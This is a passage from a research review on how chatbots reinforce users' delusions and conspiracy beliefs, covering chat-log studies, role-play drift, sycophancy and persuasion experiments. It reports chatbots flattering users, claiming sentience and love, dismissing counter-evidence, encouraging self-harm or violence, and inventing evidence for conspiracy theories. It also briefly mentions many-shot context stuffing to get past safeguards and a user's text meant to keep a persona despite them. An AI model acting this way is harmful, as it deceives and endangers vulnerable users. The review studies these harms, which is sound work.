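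Models also tend to continue whatever pattern the context contains. Security researchers have used this tendency to get past safeguards by filling the context with examples of a model giving forbidden answers. More examples make another such answer more likely. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a long run of earlier replies may weaken safeguards in the same way, even though users who are building a theory are almost certainly not trying to defeat them.

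Mehta and colleagues' statistical model of the 19 users' messages gives a rough measure of this effect. In the model, a delusional message from either side makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades turn by turn. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot's replies, but the estimates imply that only about a fifth of that effect remained after each further reply, compared with about three quarters for the chatbot's own delusional messages. Ten delusional messages in a row from the chatbot would therefore have almost four times the influence of one, while ten from the user would have only about 1.3 times the influence of one.

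In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the accumulated influence of their own earlier messages multiplied the odds of a delusional statement by at least seven. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user pushes it. Part of this pattern could have a simpler explanation, since a conversation that stays on one subject, or a role-play that nobody ends, would also produce long runs of similar replies.

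### When role-play stops being a game

A long conversation can also move a chatbot away from its usual character as a polite assistant. Users want this in fiction, where a chatbot playing a ship's computer ought to protest when the captain threatens to switch it off. But the wording of the protest is the same whether or not the user still thinks of it as fiction.

One participant in Moore and colleagues' study was writing a screenplay, became attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play the part. After the chatbot wrote love letters, the participant developed romantic feelings for it. Another participant wrote stories about cosmology, asked the chatbot to play a prophet and eventually identified it with one of the mystical beings in the stories. In both cases the chatbot was following a request, and Ms. A, the patient looking for her brother, had likewise urged ChatGPT to use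 "magical realism energy".

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave parts of the logs to newer models and read examples of the reasoning that one of them, Qwen3.5, wrote before answering. This reasoning often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In a conversation about AI sentience, Qwen3.5 wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. A user who no longer thinks of the conversation as a story could easily take an in-character reply as sincere.

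The views a model expresses can also change without any fiction. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes research in which this happened during ordinary interaction, with no attempt to manipulate the model. Moore and colleagues write that ten rounds of discussion substantially changed models' responses to a moral dilemma.

Drift matters most when the user is in danger. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations with and without a delusion, keeping the user's level of distress the same. In the paper's example, the model identifies the risk of self-harm and offers help when there is no delusion, but treats self-harm as meaningful and does not intervene when there is one.

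Moore and colleagues found a similar failure in a real chat log. A user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. This suggestion delayed the violence, but the chatbot accepted every premise of the story and endorsed the revenge.

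In the logs, users sent 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the 82 messages that expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. Only two users sent more than four of these messages, so the figures for violence describe very few people.

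### The user's own words and history

Chatbots pick up their users' way of writing. Augustin and colleagues call this linguistic alignment and review several studies of it. In one, 16 language models continued existing dialogues and adapted to the other speaker's message length, choice of small grammatical words and repetition of names. In another, of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the chatbot adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users gradually moved towards the chatbot's style. In a third, of 8,011 conversations with older models, the chatbots adapted to people more than people adapted to them.

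This kind of mirroring builds rapport between people. A chatbot's mirroring can also make a user's private vocabulary look like established terminology. "Chronoarithmics" meant nothing to anyone outside Brooks's conversation, but ChatGPT used the word fluently. A friend who has to ask what it means may seem less qualified than the chatbot to judge the theory.

Ideas, as well as words, can carry over from one part of a conversation to another. When researchers gave GPT-4o the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". Liking yellow is not evidence that someone drives a bus, but the colour influenced the answer anyway. This is called semantic leakage. A user's fear of surveillance might similarly influence answers about a neighbour or a parcel, though the studies that Augustin and colleagues review did not test this.

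A chatbot can also build new content out of the user's life, which Augustin and colleagues call hyperpersonalised generation. Their main example is a restaurant receipt that Stein-Erik Soelberg uploaded to ChatGPT, which reportedly found references in it to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Many people can see through a horoscope because it would fit almost anyone, but this analysis was specific to Soelberg, presumably because he had already told the chatbot about the people and fears in his life. If he had forgotten how much he had told it, the references would have looked to him like something ChatGPT had discovered in the receipt.

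Moore and colleagues often saw chatbots restate a user's idea, extend it and then declare it important. One user remarked that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot offered to explore this further and called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". In another log, the user asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot invented a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together.

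Nicholls and colleagues describe two kinds of sycophancy, and the distinction helps to explain these exchanges. Agreement sycophancy is open praise and affirmation, while perspective sycophancy is the less obvious adoption of the user's view of the world. They do not always occur together. A test that counts compliments would miss a chatbot that discussed the street lamp in a dry, technical tone, without compliments, but still wrote as though the father controlled it.

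There is fairly good evidence that chatbots mirror their users, but nobody has shown that closer mirroring makes a chatbot more likely to produce delusions. Mirroring also makes chatbots easier to use, as when one explains a tax form in the user's own terms.

### How objections become part of the plot

In one of the logs, a user discussing AI sentience with a chatbot brought in articles and the views of personal contacts that contradicted the idea, as worried relatives usually recommend. The chatbot dismissed both, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

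Soelberg's story seems to have absorbed an objection from his mother. According to press reports that Augustin and colleagues cite, she became angry when he switched off a printer they shared. The chatbot suggested that her reaction was "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". Her anger might have reminded him that he was dealing with an ordinary household, but it became evidence of surveillance instead. ChatGPT had similarly explained the silence of the experts Brooks contacted as a sign of how serious his findings were.

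Bayes's rule shows why such explanations are so effective. Suppose a man thinks he has built a motor that needs no fuel, and an engineer tells him it cannot work. If engineers reject 95% of useless motors and 20% of good ones, her objection should divide his odds that the motor works by 4.75. But if he believes that oil companies pay engineers to reject every motor that works, he will think a rejection is certain if his motor works and 95% likely if it does not. Her objection is then very slight evidence that the motor works, and hearing the same objection from a hundred more engineers would not change his mind.

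This defence only works if he is already convinced of the payments. If he gave them a 1-in-100 chance, a working motor would still be rejected only about 21% of the time, and the engineer's objection would divide his odds by about 4.6, almost as much as before. So he needs a separate reason to believe in the payments. A chatbot can write a detailed, fluent account of them within seconds, and he may mistake that account for evidence.

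No one knows how often chatbots explain objections away. The only figure, Moore and colleagues' 2.7%, is weak. In the hand check for this code, neither Gemini nor a majority of the human raters marked any of the 20 messages as a match. The researchers also found that many of the examples Gemini and some raters had marked did not mention any opposing evidence. The figure is a share of all chatbot messages, most of which did not follow an objection. A more useful measure would be how often chatbots dismiss counter-evidence when a user presents it.

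Users may seldom raise objections. According to Augustin and colleagues, the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found that people built on beliefs the chatbot had validated and looked for more validation, but rarely used the chatbot to test those beliefs. Brooks, who kept asking for reality checks, may therefore be unusual.

A chatbot's attempts to protect a user can also strengthen the story. Nicholls and colleagues found that some models tried to reduce harm while accepting the delusion as true. For example, a chatbot might tell a man who thinks he can edit reality to rest before using his powers again. The advice may help him sleep, but it also reinforces his belief that he has powers.

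### Affection, claimed feelings and memory

Even proof that the chatbot was wrong may not end the conversation. One participant in the chat-log study accepted that the chatbot was only an AI and might have lied, but thought it might not have known it was lying. The participant then wrote that a true friend "wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, and 15 expressed romantic interest. All 19 also treated it as sentient at some point. After a user's romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Romantic interest and claims of sentience support each other, since a declaration of love means little if the speaker has no feelings.

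These ratios exaggerate how strongly a single message affected the chatbot. "As usual" refers to the average over all the logs, including those without romance. Some users engaged in romantic role-play for long stretches, during which the chatbot would probably have expressed affection again whatever the user had just written.

Moore and colleagues also report that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, from either side, as after other messages. The researchers compared messages at the same relative point in their conversations, such as halfway through, where a conversation with twice as many messages left is twice as long overall. The result therefore means that romantic messages tended to occur in long conversations. Romance may have prolonged them, or people may have needed a long conversation before they became romantic, and the researchers could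 not tell which from this comparison. They also did not compare each user's romantic conversations with the same user's other conversations, so a few people who wrote a great deal and were in love with their chatbots could account for much of the difference.

Claims of sentience and of grand significance were also associated with longer conversations. None of these analyses measured whether users came back the next day, which would be a better test of whether affection keeps people returning.

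Beliefs about a chatbot's feelings may be harder to give up than a theory. A user can drop a theory with some embarrassment, but someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious and loves them may feel that doubt is a betrayal and that leaving would abandon a being in distress. One participant planned to stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". Several worried that a company would erase "their" chatbot.

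Some users tried to carry a chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next. One asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's character despite its safeguards, then pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior". Another user devised a ritual greeting to check that they were still talking to the same being. These tests were bound to succeed because any chatbot will take on a character if the user pastes in a description of it, but to the user, each success looked like the return of someone they knew.

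Chatbots with stored memory do some of this automatically. Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions could not have taken their present form without long contexts and memory, because a chatbot that started afresh each day could not have kept up a relationship or a theory for weeks. This is plausible, though determined users could partly make up for the lack of memory by pasting in text. Experiments have barely tested the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used stored profiles in their tests but did not follow a relationship over time.

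A chatbot is also always available. A friend who hears about the same theory every night eventually gets tired, gets annoyed or changes the subject, which can give the speaker a reason to pause. Augustin and colleagues note that a chatbot can keep producing new material for as long as the user wants it.

### Do chatbots get worse as conversations get longer?

Nicholls and colleagues tested five models and found that some became less delusional the longer a delusional conversation went on, so context isn't all that matters.

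The researchers first created a conversation of 116 turns, about 30,000 tokens long. One of them played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, and talked to GPT-5 through the ordinary ChatGPT website. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness and was keeping a log of evidence with Lee, who believed that he could edit reality. The researchers gave this history to each of the five models as though the model had written the chatbot's side. They then sent clinically worrying messages and had people rate the replies. Each model also answered the same messages in two other conditions, one with only the first 50 turns and one with no history.

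GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall, and their replies tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies, and the longer history led them to intervene more strongly. They often used the relationship to do this, for example by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that Lee would not feel betrayed by the change. All five models had the same conversation in their context, so the conversation alone cannot explain the outcome.

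GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with more history, but *DelusionEval* found that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, became somewhat less safe. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 an extra 100 messages from the real logs, the share of replies with delusional content rose by about 4 percentage points, and the share that expressed a bond with the user rose by about 6. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

The two histories differed in more than length, which may explain the conflict. Lee's story becomes steadily more alarming, so a model given all of it also sees far more signs that something is wrong. An extra 100 messages from a real log may add much familiarity but few new warning signs. The studies also used different measures and versions of the model. Length alone may make a model somewhat more compliant, while obvious signs of illness may prompt a well-trained one to step in. Neither study varied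 length and severity separately, which would be needed to test this idea.

When a model recognizes a possible mental health problem also matters. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages came from a fictional user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some about the AI. Four trained psychology students rated each reply. The table shows when some of the models first described the user's state as a possible mental health problem, and when they first advised a break from the chatbot.

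| Model | First clinical description | First advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never |

Several of the models changed abruptly. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, went along with the user for three weeks and then switched almost overnight. Claude Opus 3 never settled on either response. The four models that never recognised the problem offered more emotional support as the user got worse, responding to the distress but not its likely cause. Early recognition can also go wrong. Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as a patient too soon and withdrawing.

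Each model had only one conversation, and the messages were fixed in advance. A real user who read a worried reply on day 5 might have argued, sought help or switched to another chatbot. The messages also became more disturbed as the conversation grew longer, so a change in a model's replies on day 21 could be a response to the content or the length. The study shows that some models respond to the same decline weeks later than others, but it does not isolate the effect of a long context.

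Nearly all such tests also send their messages through the developer interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the public uses apps and websites, which researchers rarely test. Those apps and websites may add instructions or memory that change the replies.

### Two accounts of how the parts combine

Two papers from 2026 try to explain how these processes work together. Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral", a term they take from people who have been through the experience. Its three components are all chatbot behaviours: linguistic alignment, or mirroring the user's language, which earns trust; hyperpersonalised generation, which makes the belief richer; and sycophancy, which leaves it unchallenged. They suggest that the three may together help to build a delusion, and that sycophancy may contribute the most.

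Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) pay more attention to the user in *Technological folie à deux*, named after a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. They describe "bidirectional belief amplification", in which people's biases, such as favouring evidence that fits their beliefs and seeing the chatbot as a person, interact with the chatbot's tendencies to agree and play along. The chatbot strengthens the user's belief, the user expresses it more strongly, and the stronger version enters the context and affects the chatbot's next reply. Their simulation of a paranoid user and a sycophantic chatbot produced this kind of loop.

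Sycophancy alone would explain why a chatbot agrees that the phone is listening, but not where a list of suspects came from or why it included the user's own neighbours. Augustin and colleagues' account covers these additions because it separates agreeing with a belief from adding to it. Dohnány and colleagues' account better explains why the same chatbot could have little effect on one person and a large effect on another, since the strength of the loop also depends on the user's biases.

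Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison with *folie à deux* only as a metaphor. In the classic condition, a dominant person passes an existing delusion to someone else. A chatbot has no beliefs to pass on, and the story often takes shape during the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues similarly write that they use "belief" for a chatbot only as shorthand for its ability to play a character who has beliefs.

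The evidence for either account is still indirect. Augustin and colleagues describe their framework as a hypothesis, although they also write in their summary of the literature that the 19 users' logs support it. The logs contain praise, restatement and elaboration in the same conversations, but they cannot show that the combination is more harmful than any one part, because the researchers had no comparable conversations in which one part was missing. An experiment could provide that comparison by giving people chatbots that differ only in how closely they mirror the user, how much they draw on personal details or how readily they agree. Dohnány and colleagues' simulation, like the models in the last section, cannot show how strong the loop is in real users.

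The chatbot's own earlier replies may also matter more than either account suggests. In Mehta and colleagues' analysis, the chatbot's consistency with those replies was the strongest force sustaining a delusion. This consistency is not one of the three components of the amplification spiral, and Dohnány and colleagues' loop runs mainly through the user's beliefs. In GPT-5.4, too, delusional content increased with a longer history, while sycophancy did not clearly change. If self-consistency is as important as these results suggest, a chatbot that no longer flatters its users could still continue a story it helped start.

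## Experiments on whether AI conversation strengthens or weakens unfounded beliefs

Chat logs and simulations don't show what the same people would have believed if they had never talked to a chatbot. Experiments can address this by randomly assigning people to different conversations and measuring their beliefs before and after. In the first large experiments on conspiracy beliefs, talking with a chatbot for a few minutes weakened those beliefs.

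### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as the need to feel certain or special, which implies that facts should do little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the facts people usually hear are too general to persuade them. Someone who thinks the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 may ask about the temperature at which steel melts, and few of their friends will know the answer. A chatbot can answer that exact point and then the next one.

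The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the chatbot the participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. A control group talked to the chatbot about an unrelated subject. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

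Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months and found no measurable return to the old belief. Even if the 14% who didn't complete the follow-up had all gone back to their original ratings, the drop would have been 12.7 points. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, for people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

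In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published a correction to the data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20% on average, and the drop still persisted at two months, but the more exact figures above come from the original version.

Later experiments support the basic finding. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, changed various features of the conversation and found that most changes made little difference to the effect. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect also occurs when people think they are talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people's awareness that they are talking to AI.

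These experiments tested conspiracy beliefs, which many healthy people hold, rather than delusions. The chatbot was also instructed to disagree, which people who discuss a theory with a chatbot at home rarely ask it to do.

### The same method in reverse

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four studies with 3,996 Americans that tested whether a chatbot can argue people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only participants who rated theirs between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued either for the theory or against it. In all but the third study, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

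Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief averaged 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance. The study had no control group, but in earlier experiments with this method, people who talked about something else hardly changed their minds.

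Although the averages don't show it, large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. When it argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points towards its position, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Arguments for the theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

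Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o, and its safeguards made almost no difference. GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and raised belief by 11.9 points. One participant was 49% sure that the government controls people's behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals that aircraft supposedly spray. After GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, the participant was 99% sure.

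Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then received a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the transcript, rebutted the false claims. The participant who had been 99% sure about chemtrails dropped to 10%. In study 1, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, which left people about 6 points less convinced than at the start.

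This shows that a belief a chatbot has just produced is not necessarily hard to undo. But these participants had held the stronger belief for only a few minutes, told no one about it and made no decisions because of it. The researchers also admitted the deception, which a worried relative cannot do on a chatbot's behalf. The last measurement came right after the correction, so it is unclear whether the correction would last as the effect in the 2024 experiments did.

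In the first two studies, participants thought the chatbot arguing for the theory had stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the one arguing against it. They considered the two about equally unbiased. However, in a pooled analysis of all four studies in the paper, participants rated the chatbot arguing against the theory better overall. The studies suggest that participants could not easily tell when a chatbot was misleading them, but they don't establish that people prefer a chatbot that misleads them.

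### A truthfulness instruction, and misleading with true facts

In study 3, Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same tasks but also told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". With this instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when arguing for them, about two thirds less than without it. When arguing against them, it lowered belief by 11 points, almost the same as without the instruction.

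Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory at all. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, it argued for the theory, but its effect was only 64% of the ordinary GPT-4o's in study 2. The researchers preregistered the other studies but not this one, and they label its results exploratory.

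GPT-4o still raised belief slightly while mostly telling the truth. Across the first three studies, most of its claims in favour of a conspiracy theory were accurate. In the quarter of study 2 conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as in the whole study. Researchers call this "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead. A chatbot could tell someone worried about chemtrails that governments have released chemicals from aircraft to make rain, which is true, without mentioning that the trails behind airliners are condensation. The truthful bot that Chandra and colleagues simulated also misled its users by choosing which facts to report.

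Study 4 compared four newer models, all with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The table gives the results for conversations in which the chatbot was told to promote the theory. An automated fact-checker scored each claim out of 100, and claims below 40 count as false.

| Model | Average change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (study 1) | +13.6 | 26.5% |
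| GPT-4o (study 2) | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with the truthfulness instruction (study 3) | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (study 4) | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (study 4) | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (study 4) | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (study 4) | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote the conspiracy theory in about a fifth of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and in 16% it refused. The other three models promoted the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2's results show that a developer can build a capable model that mostly will not promote conspiracy theories on request. A higher share of false claims did not go with more persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro's share was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, but it changed people's minds less. With only four models, this could have many explanations, but it fits the finding that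 a chatbot can mislead people without making many false statements.

In Study 4, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot had argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one opposing it rose by 22 points. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The proportion who would publish a supporting post rose by 8 or 9 points after a conversation with Claude or Grok, which could be due to chance, and there was no clear change with Gemini.

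Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing something that might be false because it could damage their reputation. This caution is good for social media if the imaginary posts are a fair guide to real ones. It may be less good for the person who holds the belief, because friends and strangers have no opportunity to question a belief that person doesn't mention in public.

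All the chatbots in these studies were told to persuade, and most were allowed to lie. The experiments therefore measure how models can affect people's beliefs when instructed to do so. In ordinary use, nobody tells a chatbot which conclusion to argue for, though the user brings one to the conversation. Trials of sycophancy are closer to ordinary use.

### Does a flattering chatbot harden opinions?

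Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, some with a version instructed to validate their views, and some with a version instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

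*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. A disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

The validating and disagreeable chatbots produced results about five points apart. Comparing each with the control group shows that almost half of this gap came from the chatbot that disagreed. Without a control group, readers might have attributed the whole gap to flattery.

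In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to chatbots that either validated or challenged them, with or without giving facts. When the chatbots gave facts, the validating one left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging one. When they gave no facts, there was no difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This supports the earlier suggestion that adding support for a claim does more lasting damage than praise, and that a chatbot's selection of facts matters more than its tone. But views on gun control depend on values as well as facts, so a more extreme attitude is not necessarily less accurate.

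Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. After flattery, they also tended to rate themselves more favourably relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a more personal belief, that one was right in a quarrel. The published paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. Many articles still cite 1,604, the total from the 2025 preprint, because the researchers added an experiment with 801 people later.

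In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum where most readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, participants who received sycophantic replies felt more in the right by about 2 points in the first experiment, 1.5 in the second and 1 in the third. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points respectively.

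The second experiment tested whether it helps to know that the advice comes from a machine. Half the participants thought a person had written the advice. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one and, unlike Rathje and colleagues, had no control group that received no advice. If someone would have rated themselves 4 out of 7 without talking to anyone, a one-point difference could come from scores of 5 after flattery and 4 after criticism, or from scores of 4 and 3, in which case the flattery would have had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. That would be a reason for concern about chatbots that merely avoid taking sides.

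The sycophantic chatbot in the live conversations approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the result is relevant to ordinary products. But it shows only how the effects of two kinds of advice differ, not how asking a chatbot compares with not asking one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking a side. Two of its five studies also included a chatbot that challenged the user. One study lasted three weeks, far longer than the other trials. It examined how people approach their close relationships, so it does not show whether unfounded beliefs grow over the same period. It does suggest one way isolation could develop, since someone who finds other people more tiring than a chatbot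 may ask for their opinions less often.

### A sycophantic adviser that brought people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy makes people more extreme. The two economists gave 1,500 Americans ten tasks each, drawn from 30 that researchers had already used to study decision-making. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on the participant's values or preferences, such as how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

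In one task, participants had $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger. The amount would double on the way, with a 10% chance that it would be lost. Participants first said whether they leaned towards sending little or a lot. They then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes to one of two versions of a chatbot. One imitated the style of ordinary products such as ChatGPT, and the other had additional instructions to make users feel confident about their leaning.

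If agreeable advice makes people more extreme, those leaning towards a small gift should send even less after talking to the chatbot and those leaning towards a large one should send even more, widening the gap between the two groups. To combine the results from all 30 tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann measured this gap in standard deviations, which are based on how widely choices normally vary in each task.

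The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the user was already leaning, and it tended to agree with and flatter users in every task. Yet it brought the two groups' choices closer together. Their choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, and the gap was 0.22 smaller with it, a reduction of about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. The coffee task was the only one in which the gap widened by a margin that approached statistical significance.

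In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user. The added sycophancy cancelled the moderating effect of the advice, leaving the gap about the same as without any chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict what a sycophantic chatbot would do. Most (82%) predicted that it would drive people apart, and only 10% predicted that it would bring them together by as much as it did. The survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy just beforehand, which may have made them more pessimistic.

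### Can users correct for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot gives people useful information, and that people who are used to chatbots correct for the flattery. As an invented example, suppose the best advice in the sharing task is to send $1.50, but the chatbot shifts its recommendation by 30 cents towards whatever the user prefers. It suggests $1.20 to someone who wants to send almost nothing and $1.80 to someone who wants to send almost everything. If both know about the 30-cent shift, they can work back to $1.50, and both move towards it. If the chatbot instead shifts its advice by 60 cents and they still correct for only 30, they arrive at $1.20 and $1.80, so they still move closer together, but by less.

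Several results fit this account. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Choices also converged more in conversations where it stated more objective facts. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, as we would expect if people learn from experience how much to discount what a chatbot says. The researchers found no sign of a simpler explanation, that arguments against a user's view carry more weight because the user hasn't thought of them.

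The other trials fit less well with the idea that users discount flattery. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased, and some in Cheng and colleagues' study described them as "objective" or "fair". People who see no bias have no reason to correct for one, unless they do it without noticing. Conlon and Schwardmann inferred the correction from choices rather than observing it directly, and most of their evidence on this point is correlational.

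Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision, even in tasks with no correct answer. More confidence is reasonable if the advice helped, but a user would feel just as reassured if it had not.

People seem to like about as much agreement as current chatbots already provide, which would explain why the trials' results appear to conflict. Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots when the alternative is disagreement or disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than one with the amount of flattery they normally get. The ratings in the trial by Naveed and Fain followed the same pattern.

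Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's view than against it, and this imbalance showed no upward trend after 2024. These results make it less likely that the chatbot in their experiment was unusually restrained, although the comparison covers only first replies.

### What could reconcile the results

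The chatbots' instructions account for much of the disagreement between the experiments. Belief in conspiracy theories rose sharply when researchers set up the chatbot to promote them, and political attitudes hardened when researchers set it up to validate them. Ordinary chatbots did not significantly change how extreme people's attitudes were in the gun control experiment, and they moderated attitudes in the 30 tasks. The number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used is an exception, but there the ordinary chatbot could only supply examples, not advice.

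In a long conversation, a chatbot's own earlier replies might have some of the same effect as the researchers' instructions. Nobody instructed ChatGPT to argue for Allan Brooks's theory, but its weeks of agreeing with him may have had much the same effect. If so, Brooks's situation was closer to that of the people GPT-4o persuaded about chemtrails than to that of someone asking an ordinary chatbot about a tax bill. None of these experiments tested this.

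Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks that had a correct answer and tasks that did not. The results may depend more on whether the chatbot has anything useful to tell the user. People have written extensively about why the moon landings were real, and a language model can draw on that writing. ChatGPT had no existing rebuttal of "chronoarithmics" to draw on, because it and Brooks had invented the idea. In the sharing example, a user who discounts the flattery is still left with good advice. If the chatbot has no relevant knowledge and only builds on what the user has written, almost nothing is left after discounting the flattery, and a user who still treats the reply as informative can only become more convinced.

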